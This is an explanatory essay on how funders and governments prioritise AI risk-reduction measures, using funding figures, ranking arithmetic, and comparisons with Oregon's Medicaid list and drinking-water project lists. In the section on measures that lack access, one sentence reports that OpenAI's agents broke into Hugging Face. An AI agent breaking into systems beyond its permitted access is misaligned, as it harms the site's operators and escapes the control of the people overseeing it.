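# How funders and governments set priorities among AI risk-reduction measures

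## What is being ranked, and who pays for it

Advanced AI could cause a disaster if, for example, developers lost control of a capable system or somebody used one to design a pathogen. Researchers, officials and campaigners have proposed far more ways of lowering these risks than any single funder can afford, so philanthropies and governments have to decide what to pay for first. A common method is to rank the options and fund from the top until the money runs out. People in the field disagree about whether that method suits AI safety, where many bodies pay for the work and none controls the others' budgets.

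A foundation with $2 million to give away might hear from three groups that each want all of it. A university group would spend it on alignment research, the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend. A group of engineers would write a security standard for how AI companies should protect their trained models from theft. A policy team would brief legislators. The foundation's staff can't choose among them by comparing results, because the results come in different units: papers, thefts prevented, and clauses in a law.

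Real grants pose the same difficulty. Founders Pledge, a charity that advises entrepreneurs on their giving, lists $100,000 for the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, to help fund polling and press work defending the UK's position on AI safety. The case for the grant is that if Britain's safety institutions survive the current political climate, other countries can copy them. Nobody has a common measure for comparing that benefit with the value of a theorem about alignment.

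A *measure* is any action, such as the security standard, meant to lower the chance or the harm of an AI-caused disaster. A *priority list* ranks measures; the foundation might put the standard first, alignment research second and the policy team third. The *funding line* is the point on the list where the budget runs out. The foundation has $2 million and each of the three requests is for $2 million, so the line falls directly below the standard, and the alignment group gets nothing even if it was a close second.

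*Marginal value is* the good that the next dollar does, which can differ greatly from the average per dollar so far. Suppose the policy team's first million dollars paid for the two people whom legislators actually call, and another million would pay for glossier reports. The team's marginal value is then poor even though its average is excellent. *Room for more funding* is how much more money an organisation or measure could use well before its marginal value falls below that of the alternatives, and a ranking alone doesn't show it. The alignment group might have room for $1.5 million, because it knows of three researchers it would hire immediately but not a fourth.

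The *counterfactual effect* of a grant is the difference between what happens with it and what would have happened without it, including what other funders would have paid. If a second foundation would have given the alignment group $1.5 million anyway, a $2 million grant adds only $500,000 to the group's budget. The rest of the grant's effect is whatever the second foundation does with the money it saves. This problem is common in AI safety. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026), a research organisation's announcement of its 2025 funding commitments, names Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund among the principal supporters. Each funder would have to guess what the others would have done without it before it could claim credit for any share of FAR.AI's research.

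### Risks, measures and applicants

When a funder publishes its "priorities", the word may refer to risks, to measures or to applicants, and readers easily mistake one for another.

In *Resilience in the age of AI*, Wojciech Zaremba lists the risks that the OpenAI Foundation's resilience programme will address: engineered pandemics, attacks on critical computer systems, loss of human control over AI models, and harm to young people. The list shows where Zaremba sees danger, but very little about what anyone could do next. Jaan Tallinn, the co-founder of Skype and a long-standing donor to the field, has a list of measures. It includes certification of data centres, speed limits on AI development, liability laws and off-switches, according to the *ai safety funder bulletin*, a running survey of grantmakers. Grant programmes with open calls mostly rank applicants, each with a particular team,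 budget and plan.

The three orderings can differ. The most serious risk may have no promising measure against it, so money spent on it does little. A measure may look excellent in theory while no competent team wants to carry it out, so ranking it first does not get it funded. A very good team can also win support for a middling measure. Funders know this, and some deliberately favor strong teams. Coefficient Giving, the largest of them, says that when it believes in a team, it wants to fund that team generously.

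Grant size also affects which ranking matters. The Long-Term Future Fund makes grants of $5,000 to $200,000, mostly to individuals and new projects, so its staff are in practice choosing people. A funder that can spend $160 million on a single new organisation is deciding whether a line of work will exist.

### Philanthropic money in late 2026

Funding announcements use three kinds of figure. A pledge states an intention to give, a commitment is a grant the funder has approved, and a payment is money the recipient has received. The gaps between these figures have hurt people before. *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*, a history of the field's finances up to 2024, estimates that the FTX Future Fund gave about $32 million to AI safety projects between February and August 2022. The fund's parent company went bankrupt that November, and many recipients of later grants had to return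 the money.

The field was small until recently. The same history cites an estimate of $9 million for all AI safety spending in 2017, and puts the 2023 AI safety spending of Open Philanthropy, then probably the field's largest funder, at about $46 million. Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, gets its money mainly from Cari Tuna and her husband Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook.

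Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, from autumn 2026, reports commitments of $168 million for technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, with 2026 on track to pass $1 billion. In August 2026 alone the organisation committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025. Many of these commitments cover more than one year. Redwood Research, a technical laboratory, is to get more than $70 million over two years, and Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, $68 million over three. A good part of the 2026 total will therefore pay salaries in 2027 and 2028. The largest commitment is the $160 million already mentioned for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation under Geoffrey Irving.

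Coefficient Giving has also begun recruiting founders for ambitious AI safety initiatives through *Project Tailwind*, which uses talent scouts and offers a bounty to anyone who refers a successful founder. The blog Astral Codex Ten quotes terms of up to $2 million to develop an idea, up to $20 million to build an organisation at scale, and more in exceptional cases. These are limits per project and don't imply a total, so it would be a mistake to count Tailwind as additional to the year's billion.

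The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, is potentially much bigger. Most of its wealth is a stake in the company. Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026) quotes a New York Times report on the foundation's tax filing, which valued its holdings at the end of 2025 at about $140.2 billion in equity plus rights to a further $26.8 billion in shares. The foundation started 2025 with about $14 million on hand and awarded about $41 million to more than 200 organisations that year.

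In October 2025 the OpenAI Foundation committed $25 billion to curing diseases and to "AI resilience" but, as WTOP News' *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants* (2026) points out, gave no time frame. In March 2026 its board chair, Bret Taylor, wrote in *Update on the OpenAI Foundation* that it expected to invest at least $1 billion over the next year, including early instalments of the $25 billion. By early December the foundation had approved $1 billion in grant commitments within eight months and paid out several hundred million, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026), a Chinese news report on the same tax filing. The foundation has therefore largely turned its one-year pledge into grant commitments and paid part of them, but most of the $25 billion is still only promised.

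It is harder to tell how much of this lowers the risk of an AI disaster. The billion covers four programmes: life sciences, jobs and the economy, AI resilience, and community grants. Zaremba notes that the first $100 million went to life sciences. OpenAI Foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026) announced another $50 million on 1 October for 163 American nonprofits, among them arts organisations and local newsrooms. These grants may be worthwhile, but they aren't risk-reduction measures in the sense used here. The *ai safety funder bulletin* estimates that $250 million will go to AI safety in 2026.

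The bulletin is also the handiest guide to the middling and smaller funders, provided one remembers how it arrives at its numbers.

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Guess for 2026 | Basis of the 2026 guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longview Philanthropy | $60m | $350m | Growth in its published total from January to June, doubled |
| Macroscopic | $30m | $100m | A job advertisement |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund (Tallinn) | $35m | $30m | An announced range of $20m to $40m |
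| Schmidt Sciences | $10m | $20m | An estimate, without a published total |
| Manifund | $6m | $6m | Giving in the first half of the year |
| BlueDot Impact | none | $4m | A LinkedIn post about a planned tenfold increase |

Adding Coefficient, the OpenAI Foundation and one newcomer brings the 2026 guesses to nearly $1.8 billion, more than half of it from Coefficient. The total is imprecise, partly because these funders also give to one another, so some money is counted twice. The bulletin's 2025 figure for Coefficient is $400 million, while Coefficient's own is $351 million, probably because the bulletin adds up all public grants from two Coefficient funds and Coefficient counts by type of work. The money would still be concentrated after any plausible correction. Coefficient uses its internal ranking to decide where roughly half of the philanthropic money goes, and everyone else has to take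 that into account when choosing what to fund.

### Governments, companies and a pooled fund

Public money is harder to isolate because governments often spend it jointly with others. In April 2023 the British government announced £100 million for a taskforce on advanced AI models. The taskforce later became the UK AI Security Institute. The US National Science Foundation planned $20 million in AI safety research grants over 2023 and 2024, and $5 million of that came from Open Philanthropy.

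AI companies spend on safety mainly through their own staff. *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* put the safety teams of four companies at about $32 million a year, but that estimate relied on headcounts that gave Anthropic 164 employees and is now only of historical use. This in-house work doesn't go through any outside funder's priority-setting. OpenAI's *advancing independent research ai alignment* argues that companies should pursue research that needs frontier models and heavy computing, while independent researchers explore new directions. Companies also pay for some independent research. Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* describes a joint fund of over $10 million that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI set up in late 2023 with several charitable partners, including Tallinn.

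The Alignment Project is a larger version of the same idea, with governments at the centre. The UK AI Security Institute launched it in July 2025 with over £15 million. The institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* announced the first awards and another £12 million, bringing the total to £27 million. The backers include Canadian and Australian government institutes, two British public research funders, the companies Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and OpenAI, and philanthropies such as Schmidt Sciences. The £27 million therefore includes private money, with £5.6 million, about a fifth, coming from OpenAI alone. The first 60 projects haven't received the full amount, which is the total available to the programme, and a second round was planned for the summer of 2026.

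More than 800 applications arrived from 466 institutions in 42 countries. Staff scored each for relevance, feasibility, innovation, actionability and the capability of the team, and shortlisted 101. The shortlisted applicants refined their plans and budgets with the institute's help. Expert reviewers and a moderation board then chose 60, about one in thirteen of the original applications.

The winning projects show the range of work the reviewers had to compare. LawZero, a nonprofit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is building a system in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them. The economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris are studying how rules and incentives could govern AI systems, including what such systems should remember or forget. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford are testing a training method whose outcome follows a known probability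 distribution, which they hope will let developers predict what kind of model they will get. All three projects are alignment research, a single type of risk-reduction measure, but ranking them on a common scale must still have taken a good deal of judgement.

A pooled fund also makes it fairly easy to see what an extra contribution does. BusinessToday's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund* reports OpenAI's assurance that its $7.5 million (£5.6 million) grant creates no new selection process, has no influence on the existing one, and only lets the institute support more of the projects it has vetted. The money therefore funds projects further down a list that other people have drawn up. Individual projects typically get between £50,000 and £1 million, so it might cover perhaps half a dozen more or many more than that. The assurance matters because the work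 could prove awkward for the companies that help pay for it, but it is still the donor's own account.

Small donors still have a role. The Long-Term Future Fund drew about half of its 2022 income from direct donations, and Manifund runs an open platform where regrantors each decide independently how to give away a budget. Astral Codex Ten holds that billionaires have most of the obvious things covered, but it directs small donors towards partisan organisations and political candidates, some of whom can't accept certain kinds of institutional money. Its reasoning is that a small donation makes more difference where large funders can't give.

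People hold four competing views on how these bodies should choose. Some want a single ranked list of measures, which funders would pay for in order down to a cutoff. Others reply that many of the most useful measures are held up by a lack of legal authority or capable people, and that new money won't supply either. A third group would have each funder keep its own ranking but share the costs of finding and assessing applicants, roughly as the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the newer Lightcone Commons do. A fourth group wants funders to deliberately back different approaches, because nobody yet knows which will work.

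## The case for one ranked list with a funding line

A funder with a limited budget trades measures off against each other whether or not it writes the trade-offs down. If a government pays for a security standard and turns away an alignment group, someone has judged the standard a better use of the money, and outsiders usually never learn why. Publishing a ranked list turns that judgement into a claim that people can dispute. An engineer who thinks the standard is useless can ask why it ranks first and what evidence the officials had.

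A ranked list also shows a government what more money would buy. In 1991 Oregon had a ranked list of 709 medical treatments that it might cover through Medicaid, the American public insurance programme for people on low incomes. Legislators voted to raise Medicaid spending by 10% and drew the line at number 587, the Los Angeles Times (1991) reported. A slightly larger budget would have covered the next few treatments on the list, starting with surgery for a slipped disc at number 588.

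Oregon has more recently tried budgeting without a ranking. In 2026 Governor Tina Kotek faced a $421 million gap in the state's Medicaid budget and asked a panel of 18 people how to close it. According to KLCC's *Oregon eyes $421 million in Medicaid cuts* (2026), the panel met in private every two weeks for six months and then handed her more than 40 options, with no consensus on which to choose. She had five months left to work out the order herself. The comparison is a little unfair to the panel, which had to weigh administrative savings and doctors' pay as well as treatments. (Oregon still has its ranked list, but federal officials no longer let the state use it to make cuts.)

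Ranking risks is no substitute for ranking measures. Britain's National Security Risk Assessment scores each risk by likelihood and impact. In *Preparing for Extreme Risks* (2021), a House of Lords select committee noted that a pandemic had been in the top tier of security risks for a decade before COVID-19, yet the country was plainly unprepared. The committee thought the scoring might give officials false confidence about their priorities. It also found that governments have little incentive to pay for prevention, even though prevention is much cheaper than response. A list of measures with their costs would at least have shown ministers which preparations they were not funding.

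### Where cost-benefit analysis would put the line

A ranking puts measures in order but does not determine how much to spend in total. Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis, which American agencies already apply to road safety and pollution rules, would justify spending far more on preventing catastrophes than governments do now.

They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least five billion people. Borrowing estimates from the philosopher Toby Ord, they take the risk over the next century to be 10% from AI, 5% from nuclear war and 3% from engineered pandemics. If the three are independent, the combined risk is at least 17% for the century, or about 1.85% per decade. An American alive today would then have roughly a 1% chance of dying in such a catastrophe within ten years, about ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

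Shulman and Thornley propose a package of measures that includes vaccine prototypes, better detection of pathogens, nuclear arms control, and research on AI alignment and governance. They project that it would cost less than $400 billion over a decade and cut the risk of catastrophe in that decade by at least 0.1 percentage points. The benefit to the United States follows in four steps:

1. A catastrophe would kill at least five people in nine, so a cut of 0.1 points lowers each American's risk of death by about 0.055 points.
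2. Across 330 million people, that saves 181,500 lives in expectation.
3. American agencies put a money value on a life saved by working out what people will pay for small reductions in their own risk of death. At $7 million a life, the bottom of the Department of Transportation's range, the benefit is $1.27 trillion.
4. If the whole benefit arrives only after ten years, a discount rate of 7% a year reduces it to $646 billion.

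The package therefore passes the cost-benefit test by over $200 billion, on assumptions that are mostly unfavorable to it. Shulman and Thornley think a 0.5 percentage point cut in risk is more reasonable. With that cut, the department's main figure of $11.8 million per life and a 3% discount rate, the benefits are more than 20 times the cost. About 79% of the benefit would go to Americans who are already alive. This matters to Shulman and Thornley because other advocates base their case on the enormous number of people who might live in the future, an argument that would justify sacrifices voters would never accept.

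The weak point is the 0.1-point cut in risk, which Shulman and Thornley don't derive. They ask readers to picture a huge number of worlds like ours and claim that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them. On their other assumptions the package breaks even at about 0.06 points, so their guess could be somewhat too high and the package would still be worth funding, but nobody has measured the effect. They also estimated that the world was then spending less than $100 million a year on reducing catastrophic risk from AI. Coefficient Giving alone committed over three times that in 2025, so some of the easy gains may already have been made.

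The calculation is also hard to use for ranking measures, because it covers the package as a whole. Shulman and Thornley say the best measures in the package would have better ratios than the average, but they don't work out which those are. A government could accept every number above and still not know whether to put alignment research ahead of vaccine prototypes.

### The arithmetic of ranking

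Suppose there are *n* measures. Measure *i* costs *cᵢ* and yields a benefit *bᵢ*, and the budget is *B*. Let *xᵢ* be the share of measure *i* that the funder pays for, from 0 (nothing) to 1 (all of it). The funder wants to

maximise *b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + bₙxₙ*

subject to *c₁x₁ + c₂x₂ + … + cₙxₙ ≤ B*.

The solution is to divide each measure's benefit by its cost, rank the measures by the result, and fund them from the top. The measure at the funding line gets whatever money remains. No other allocation produces more total benefit, because moving a pound from a measure above the line to one below it gives up the first measure's benefit per pound (*b/c*) in exchange for the second's, which is no larger.

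The proof needs three assumptions. Measures must be divisible, so that half the money buys half the measure. Returns must be constant, so that the last pound does as much good as the first (with diminishing returns, a measure's place on the list would change as money went into it). And one measure must not change the value of another.

Here is what happens when measures are not divisible and the budget is 10:

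| Measure | Cost | Benefit | Benefit ÷ cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 9 | 1.5 |
| B | 5 | 7 | 1.4 |
| C | 5 | 7 | 1.4 |

A has the best ratio, so the funder buys it and has 4 left, which is too little for B or C. The total benefit is 9. Buying B and C instead would have used the whole budget and yielded 14, so following the ranking loses more than a third of the achievable benefit.

The loss comes from the size of the measures relative to the budget, not from the ratios. If the funder could have spent the leftover 4 on four-fifths of B, the total benefit would have been 14.6, more than that of B and C together. With constant returns and independent measures, the loss can never exceed the benefit of the first measure that doesn't fit. A funder making hundreds of small grants can therefore ignore the problem, but one making a few very large grants has to account for it. Coefficient's $160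 million commitment to Resolution, for example, is around a sixth of what it expects to commit in all of 2026.

A funder could avoid the loss by comparing whole combinations of measures. A computer can do this easily when the list is short, but the funder gives up much of what made a ranked list attractive. At a budget of 10, the best choice is B and C. At 11, it is A and one of the other two, for a total of 16, so a government that found one more unit of money would have to drop a measure it had already chosen. If that measure were C, the people working on it could reasonably object. The funder also could no longer use the list to see the value of the next pound.

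Shulman and Thornley give a good example of measures that change each other's value. In it, an engineered pathogen has a 10% chance of infecting more than 1,000 people this decade and, if it does, a 10% chance of destroying civilisation, so the overall risk is 1%. Paying laboratories to do safer research would halve the first probability, and monitoring wastewater for new pathogens would halve the second. Each measure on its own removes half a percentage point of risk, but once the monitoring is in place, safer research removes only a quarter of a point. Adding up separate scores for the two measures would suggest that they remove the entire risk, when together they remove three-quarters of it.

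Scoring measures one at a time can also underrate those that depend on each other. A security standard may do nothing without auditors to enforce it, and auditors may have nothing to check without a standard, so both would rank at the bottom of the list if scored separately. A list-maker can enter the two as a single item, but only after noticing the connection.

### Oregon's ranked list of treatments

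Since 1994, Oregon's Prioritized List of Health Services has helped determine what the state's Medicaid programme covers. Its main champion was John Kitzhaber, an emergency doctor who became governor. When money ran short, Oregon intended to keep everybody insured and stop paying for the least important treatments, whereas other states would remove people from the programme.

Oregon first used something very close to the ratio rule. In *A Brief History of Health Services Prioritization in Oregon*, DiPrete and Coffman, who both worked on the plan for the state, describe how a commission asked hundreds of specialists to judge how well thousands of treatments worked, collected prices, and surveyed 1,001 residents about how much different symptoms mattered. It then ranked the treatments by cost relative to health improvement. The commissioners, both doctors and laypeople, rejected the result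 because cheap, effective treatments for minor complaints, such as teeth pushed out of line by thumb-sucking, ranked above moderately expensive treatments for very serious illnesses. DiPrete and Coffman concluded that the formula could be used to price a remedy but not to judge whether the condition was important enough to treat. The academic review *Priority setting in health care* gives public outcry as the reason for dropping the method.

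A defender of the ratio rule could reply, perhaps rightly, that the arithmetic was sound and the commission had measured benefit badly. But this would do little to reassure a government official, since the commissioners discovered that the measure was bad only because they already had strong views about where appendicitis and crooked teeth belonged in the ranking.

The present method dates from 2008, and cost has almost disappeared from it. Each line on the list pairs a condition with its treatment. As the Oregon Health Authority's *Prioritization Methodology* (2013) sets out, the commission first assigns the line to one of nine categories. Maternity and newborn care carries a weight of 100, prevention 95 and the management of chronic disease 75, falling to 5 for conditions that clear up by themselves and 1 for care that makes little difference. The commission then scores the line for its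 effect on healthy life (0 to 10) and, from 0 to 5 each, for suffering, effects on other people and the vulnerability of those affected. Two of the categories also get points for preventing complications. The final score is

category weight × sum of those scores × effectiveness (0 to 5) × need for treatment (0 to 1).

Schizophrenia gets 75 × (8 + 4 + 4 + 0) × 3 × 1, or 3,600. A mild sprain gets 5 × (1 + 1 + 0 + 0) × 2 × 0.1, or 2. Cost only breaks ties. The commissioners move a line by hand when its position still looks wrong. They did this for fewer than 5% of lines under this method and more than 70% under the previous one.

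Ranking the list and drawing the funding line are separate jobs. According to Kitzhaber's *The Oregon Health Plan*, an independent actuarial firm originally worked out the cost of each item, and the legislature then decided how far down the list to fund. Legislators can't change the order, so one who wants to help a particular group of patients must also fund every item ranked above that group's treatment.

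The 2026 list has 641 lines, and Oregon funds the first 470. Line 471 is keratoconjunctivitis, an inflammation of the eye. The line has always had exceptions, and some cover treatments that affect one another. In *Prioritized List Conversation Follow-Ups*, Sandoe (2025), the state's Medicaid director, gives the example of allergy shots for hay fever, which are below the line. A health plan will pay for them if the patient also has asthma, because treating the allergy improves the asthma. The state also pays for diagnostic visits and tests, whatever the diagnosis.

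Oregon has had much less success in moving the line. The federal government, which pays part of the Medicaid bill, has refused since 2012 to let the state raise the line to cut benefits. Keratoconjunctivitis was the first unfunded condition in 2012 and still is, although the numbering has changed. Before the plan began, federal lawyers decided that the survey of residents might reflect prejudice against disabled people and made the commission remove it from the ranking.

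The funding line is due to disappear. The Oregon Health Authority's *Notice of Intent* (2026) explains that federal officials require the agency to stop deciding coverage by rank from 1 January 2027. A state spokesperson told The Lund Report that this was partly because the list left out some services that Medicaid must cover. The commission will go on reviewing evidence, and the list will remain as guidance on which treatments are medically necessary. Kitzhaber has objected that the change takes decisions further from public view. In Willamette Week's *John Kitzhaber Is Still Fighting for His Oregon Health Plan* (2026), he said that no other state has a transparent, public and accountable way of choosing its benefits.

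The savings from the funding line were modest. DiPrete and Coffman reported in 2007 that the funded part of the list cost about 90% as much as the whole, because much of the most expensive care ranked high. The agency expects the extra services it must cover in 2027 to add only 0.7% to the rates it pays health plans. Sandoe says many treatments below the line would fail other states' tests of medical necessity anyway. Oregon has shown that a government can maintain a public ranking for three decades, but after 2012 its legislature could no longer use the ranking to make cuts.

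### Project lists for drinking water

American states use a plainer sort of list to pay for water pipes and treatment plants. Each state has a revolving fund, which the rules circulated by Senator Padilla's office (2026) define as an account for federal grants, the state's own contribution, loan repayments and interest. It offers cheap loans and some extra subsidy, and states have a good deal of flexibility in running it, as EPA (2024), the federal environment agency, explains. Once a year the state prepares an Intended Use Plan and consults the public on it. The federal rules, as they appear in the eCFR, the online code of federal regulations, lead to roughly this procedure:

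1. The state gives every proposed project a priority and puts it on a comprehensive list, with the date when it expects to fund the project if it knows one.
2. It identifies the projects that it expects to pay for with the money in this year's plan. These form the fundable list, or the fundable portion if the state keeps everything on one list.
3. If a project on the fundable list isn't ready, the state may bypass it, provided that the plan has set out in advance when a bypass can happen.
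4. The money then has to go to the highest-ranked project on the comprehensive list that is ready to proceed. A state that bypasses a project for any other reason must explain why.

If a state fund has $30 million for town projects and the top five on its list cost $10 million each, it can pay for the first three. If the second and fourth towns haven't finished their designs, the second project's $10 million goes to the fifth. An official who would rather help the ninth would have to bypass projects that are ready, and the state would have to explain why.

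New York separates merit from readiness even more clearly. Its regulations, which Justia reproduces, provide for a multi-year list of every project the health department has scored, and staff can add to it continuously. A second list contains only those projects developed enough to go ahead in the current funding cycle, ranked from highest score to lowest. The funding list is drawn from this second list. An unready project can therefore keep a high score without delaying funding for projects that are ready. The same arrangement would help an AI safety funder whose top-ranked measure has no team yet.

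### Whether AI measures meet the conditions

Both lists work because one body controls the budget, the outcomes are similar enough to compare, and somebody can estimate the costs. The drinking-water funds easily meet all three conditions. A state has one account, every project is supposed to make water safer, and a town applying for a loan knows roughly how much it needs to borrow. Oregon met the conditions less well, mainly because the federal government was also paying.

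No single funder pays for all AI safety work. The federal government was able to stop Oregon from moving its funding line, and a list that needed the agreement of Coefficient, the OpenAI Foundation and the British government would be even harder to use. Separate national lists would also miss some good measures. Shulman and Thornley imagine a measure that costs $1 trillion and cuts the risk of catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points. On their cautious figures, it is too expensive for the United States alone, but a group of countries should fund it and share the cost. It would fall below the line on every country's list unless the countries agreed to pay for it together.

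Comparable outcomes are the hardest condition to meet. Shulman and Thornley offer a common unit, the reduction in the probability of catastrophe, which a funder could in principle use to score a theorem, a security standard and a briefing for legislators. Oregon's experience is mildly encouraging, because the commission had good outcome studies for only a minority of treatments and relied on clinicians' judgement for the rest. But those clinicians had seen whether patients recovered, whereas nobody has observed a research grant preventing an AI catastrophe, so an expert who scores AI measures is mostly scoring a theory of how the disaster would occur. The difference between 1.5 and 1.4 that put A above B in the worked example would mean very little if the true figures could be several times higher or lower.

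Costs look easier to estimate, at least for research, because applicants submit budgets. The cost of a law depends more on whose spending is counted. Jaan Tallinn's list of measures includes speed limits on AI development and liability rules, which would cost a treasury almost nothing to enact but might cost companies and their customers a great deal. If the ranked list counts only public spending, such laws will have very high ratios of benefit to cost and rank near the top, whether or not any parliament would pass them. If it counts the cost to everyone, as Shulman and Thornley's method requires, a funding line based on the government's budget no longer makes sense for these laws.

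No government or research institute appears to have kept or proposed a costed, ranked list of AI risk-reduction measures with a funding line. The nearest working example is probably the Alignment Project, the UK AI Security Institute's pooled fund. One board makes the final choice, and applicants state how much funding they need. Most grants are small relative to the total, so the problem of A, B and C would have little effect on the fund. It has these advantages because it supports only alignment research, so its board never has to decide whether the money would do more good spent on a security standard or a liability law.

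## The case that many measures need authority or people, not new money

A funding line matters only to measures that lack money. A foundation could put compulsory audits of AI companies at the top of its list, set aside $50 million for them and see nothing happen, because a foundation can't make a company open its records. People who hold the second of the four views think many of the best measures are also held back by something other than a lack of money. They think a funder should ask what is holding a measure back before ranking it.

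### What different measures lack

Access to computing power depends mostly on money. Researchers need a lot of computing power to study modern AI models, and universities can't afford enough. Ord (2021) recommended in *Proposal for a New 'Three Lines of Defence' Approach to UK Risk* that the British government fund a pool of free or subsidised computing power for safety research and other socially useful work. This doesn't require a new law first, because anyone with the money can rent computing time.

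Illinois's SB 315, on independent audits of AI developers, places most of its costs on the developers, so the state needs little new money. The audits do need legal authority. A donor could train auditors or pay to audit a company that volunteers, but the companies that most need auditing may be the least likely to volunteer.

Coefficient Giving has money but is short of staff. According to *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a recruitment post by its staff, it closed one of its open calls for proposals so that its grantmakers could look for founders to fill gaps in the field, though they would have preferred to do both.

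Other work depends on access to a company's models or records. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, OpenAI brought in two outside groups to investigate. One was Redwood Research, which Coefficient funds (Stan, 2026, *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*). Coefficient's grants had paid for the expertise, but Redwood still needed OpenAI to give it access.

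Finally, some measures need someone to make a decision. Ord wants Britain to promise not to put AI systems into the command and control of its nuclear weapons. The Ministry of Defence would work out how to make this commitment credible before the government made it. He puts the initial cost at zero.

What a measure lacks can change. Once an audit law is in force, audits may still lack people who know how to audit an AI company. Donors can also help when a measure lacks legal authority, by paying people to draft laws and brief legislators. But a campaign for audits is a different measure from the audits, and it can fail. If each campaign costs $5 million and has a one-in-ten chance of getting a law passed, donors should expect to spend an average of $50 million per law.

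### Ranking when staff run out before money

A shortage of staff also changes the arithmetic of ranking. Suppose that measure *i*, besides its cost *cᵢ* and benefit *bᵢ*, takes *hᵢ* days of the funder's staff time, and that the staff have *H* days between them. If *xᵢ* is again the share of the measure that the funder pays for, there is a second limit to respect:

*h₁x₁ + h₂x₂ + … + hₙxₙ ≤ H*.

If money runs out first, the funder should rank measures by benefit per dollar (*b/c*). If staff time runs out first, it should rank them by benefit per day (*b/h*), and the two rankings can be very different. (When both limits apply, the funder has to put a price on a day of staff time and add it to each measure's cost.)

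Take a foundation with $60 million and 100 days of staff time. It can choose between large grants to established organisations and small grants to newcomers:

| | Cost | Staff days | Benefit | Benefit per $1m | Benefit per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One large grant | $10m | 20 | 30 | 3 | 1.5 |
| One small grant | $0.1m | 5 | 1 | 10 | 0.2 |

The small grants do over three times as much good per dollar. But if the staff spend their 100 days only on small grants, they can make 20 of them, which uses $2 million and achieves a benefit of 20. In the same time they could make five large grants and achieve 150. The foundation should therefore make the large grants, even though this leaves $10 million unspent. Because staff time is the limit, another million dollars would add no benefit that year, while another day of staff time would add 1.5.

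The numbers are invented, but they illustrate how a field can have plenty of money and still leave good small projects unfunded. A donor with $100,000 and some spare time may do a lot of good by funding projects whose proposals a large foundation has no time to read.

### How governments separate money from decisions

Ord's proposal is named after a method that banks use to manage risk. The first line of defence would be eight new units inside government departments, each with two to six civil servants responsible for a type of extreme risk, such as AI or biological weapons. The second line would be a chief risk officer with a small office, who would hold departments to account. The third would be an independent institute with a staff of 13, which would audit the government's work and make recommendations.

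Ord prices a minimal version at £8.26 million. The three lines cost £4.12 million a year, nearly all of it for staff and their offices, and a fund of £4.14 million would let the chief risk officer begin on a set of recommendations from researchers at Oxford and Cambridge. (His summary describes only the £4.12 million as annual, while the body of the proposal makes both sums annual.) Most of the recommendations come with a cost beside them, and these are the ones that bear most directly on AI and engineered pathogens:

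| Recommendation | Ord's initial cost per year |
|---|---|
| Bring AI experts into government and create 16 posts for them | £1.62m |
| A permanent team to run exercises on cyberattacks and internet failures | £788,000 |
| A new body to track progress in AI | £570,000 |
| A safety authority for defence software | £538,000 |
| Keep AI out of nuclear command and control | Zero: a policy change |
| Screen all orders of synthetic DNA for dangerous pathogens | Zero: a policy change |
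| A pool of computing power for safety research | Not yet costed |

Two of the seven recommendations need a decision but no new budget. The total cost of Ord's minimal version is less informative, since it is low partly because the expensive items are left for later. The recommendations on AI, biosecurity and defence account for the whole £4.14 million, so the fund contains nothing for the computing pool or for extra research on extreme risks. In a version of *Three lines of defence* that he submitted to Parliament, Ord says both would need separate money from philanthropists or the government.

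The parliamentary version also shows that money was only a small part of the problem. It mentions that philanthropists might contribute about £5 million, some 60% of the cost, and that about 20 experts were interested in leading or working in the new bodies. Ord lists the funding separately from the "personnel decision" to appoint a senior official to run the system, an appointment no donor could make.

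The zeros in the table need more caution. British officials often say that a department will do something "within existing resources", meaning that it gets no extra budget, but its staff still have to do the work. Elsewhere in the proposal, Ord prices a fifth of one senior official's year at £19,000. If five policy changes each take that much time, they use a full year of an official's time, worth about £95,000, without appearing as new spending.

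Besides the salary, a new task takes time from other work. An official who spends one day a week on nuclear command has one day less for everything else. Losing that day could matter little, or it could delay something more important. Ord's AI unit would have three people, two of whom would mainly coordinate with other parts of government. The unit would also have to work out the cost of the computing pool, a research fund and training for civil servants. If it took on a fourth task that needed no new money, that task or one of these three would probably have to wait.

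American military commanders draw up a separate list of needs that lack money. Federal law requires the heads of the armed services and the combatant commands to send Congress their "unfunded priorities" within ten days of the president's budget. An item qualifies if it meets an established military need and the officer would have requested it had there been more money, or if the need arose after officials drew up the budget. The officer states how much money each item requires and ranks the items by urgency. A project stuck because nobody has the authority to approve it doesn't belong on the list.

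Congress can therefore see what each commander would do with extra funds. But each command submits its own ranking, so Congress can't tell from the lists whether the Navy's third item matters more than the Army's first. Commanders also have an incentive to leave a popular item out of the main budget in the hope that Congress will add it back. Still, a government AI institute could easily copy the rule by listing what it would do next with more money, giving a price for each item, and leaving out anything that is waiting for a law.

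Congress relies on the Congressional Budget Office to estimate the cost of nearly every bill that a full committee approves. The office distinguishes spending that the bill itself requires from spending that will happen only if Congress later approves the money. It reports separately on duties that the bill would place on companies or state governments, including whether the cost of those duties is likely to exceed a set threshold.

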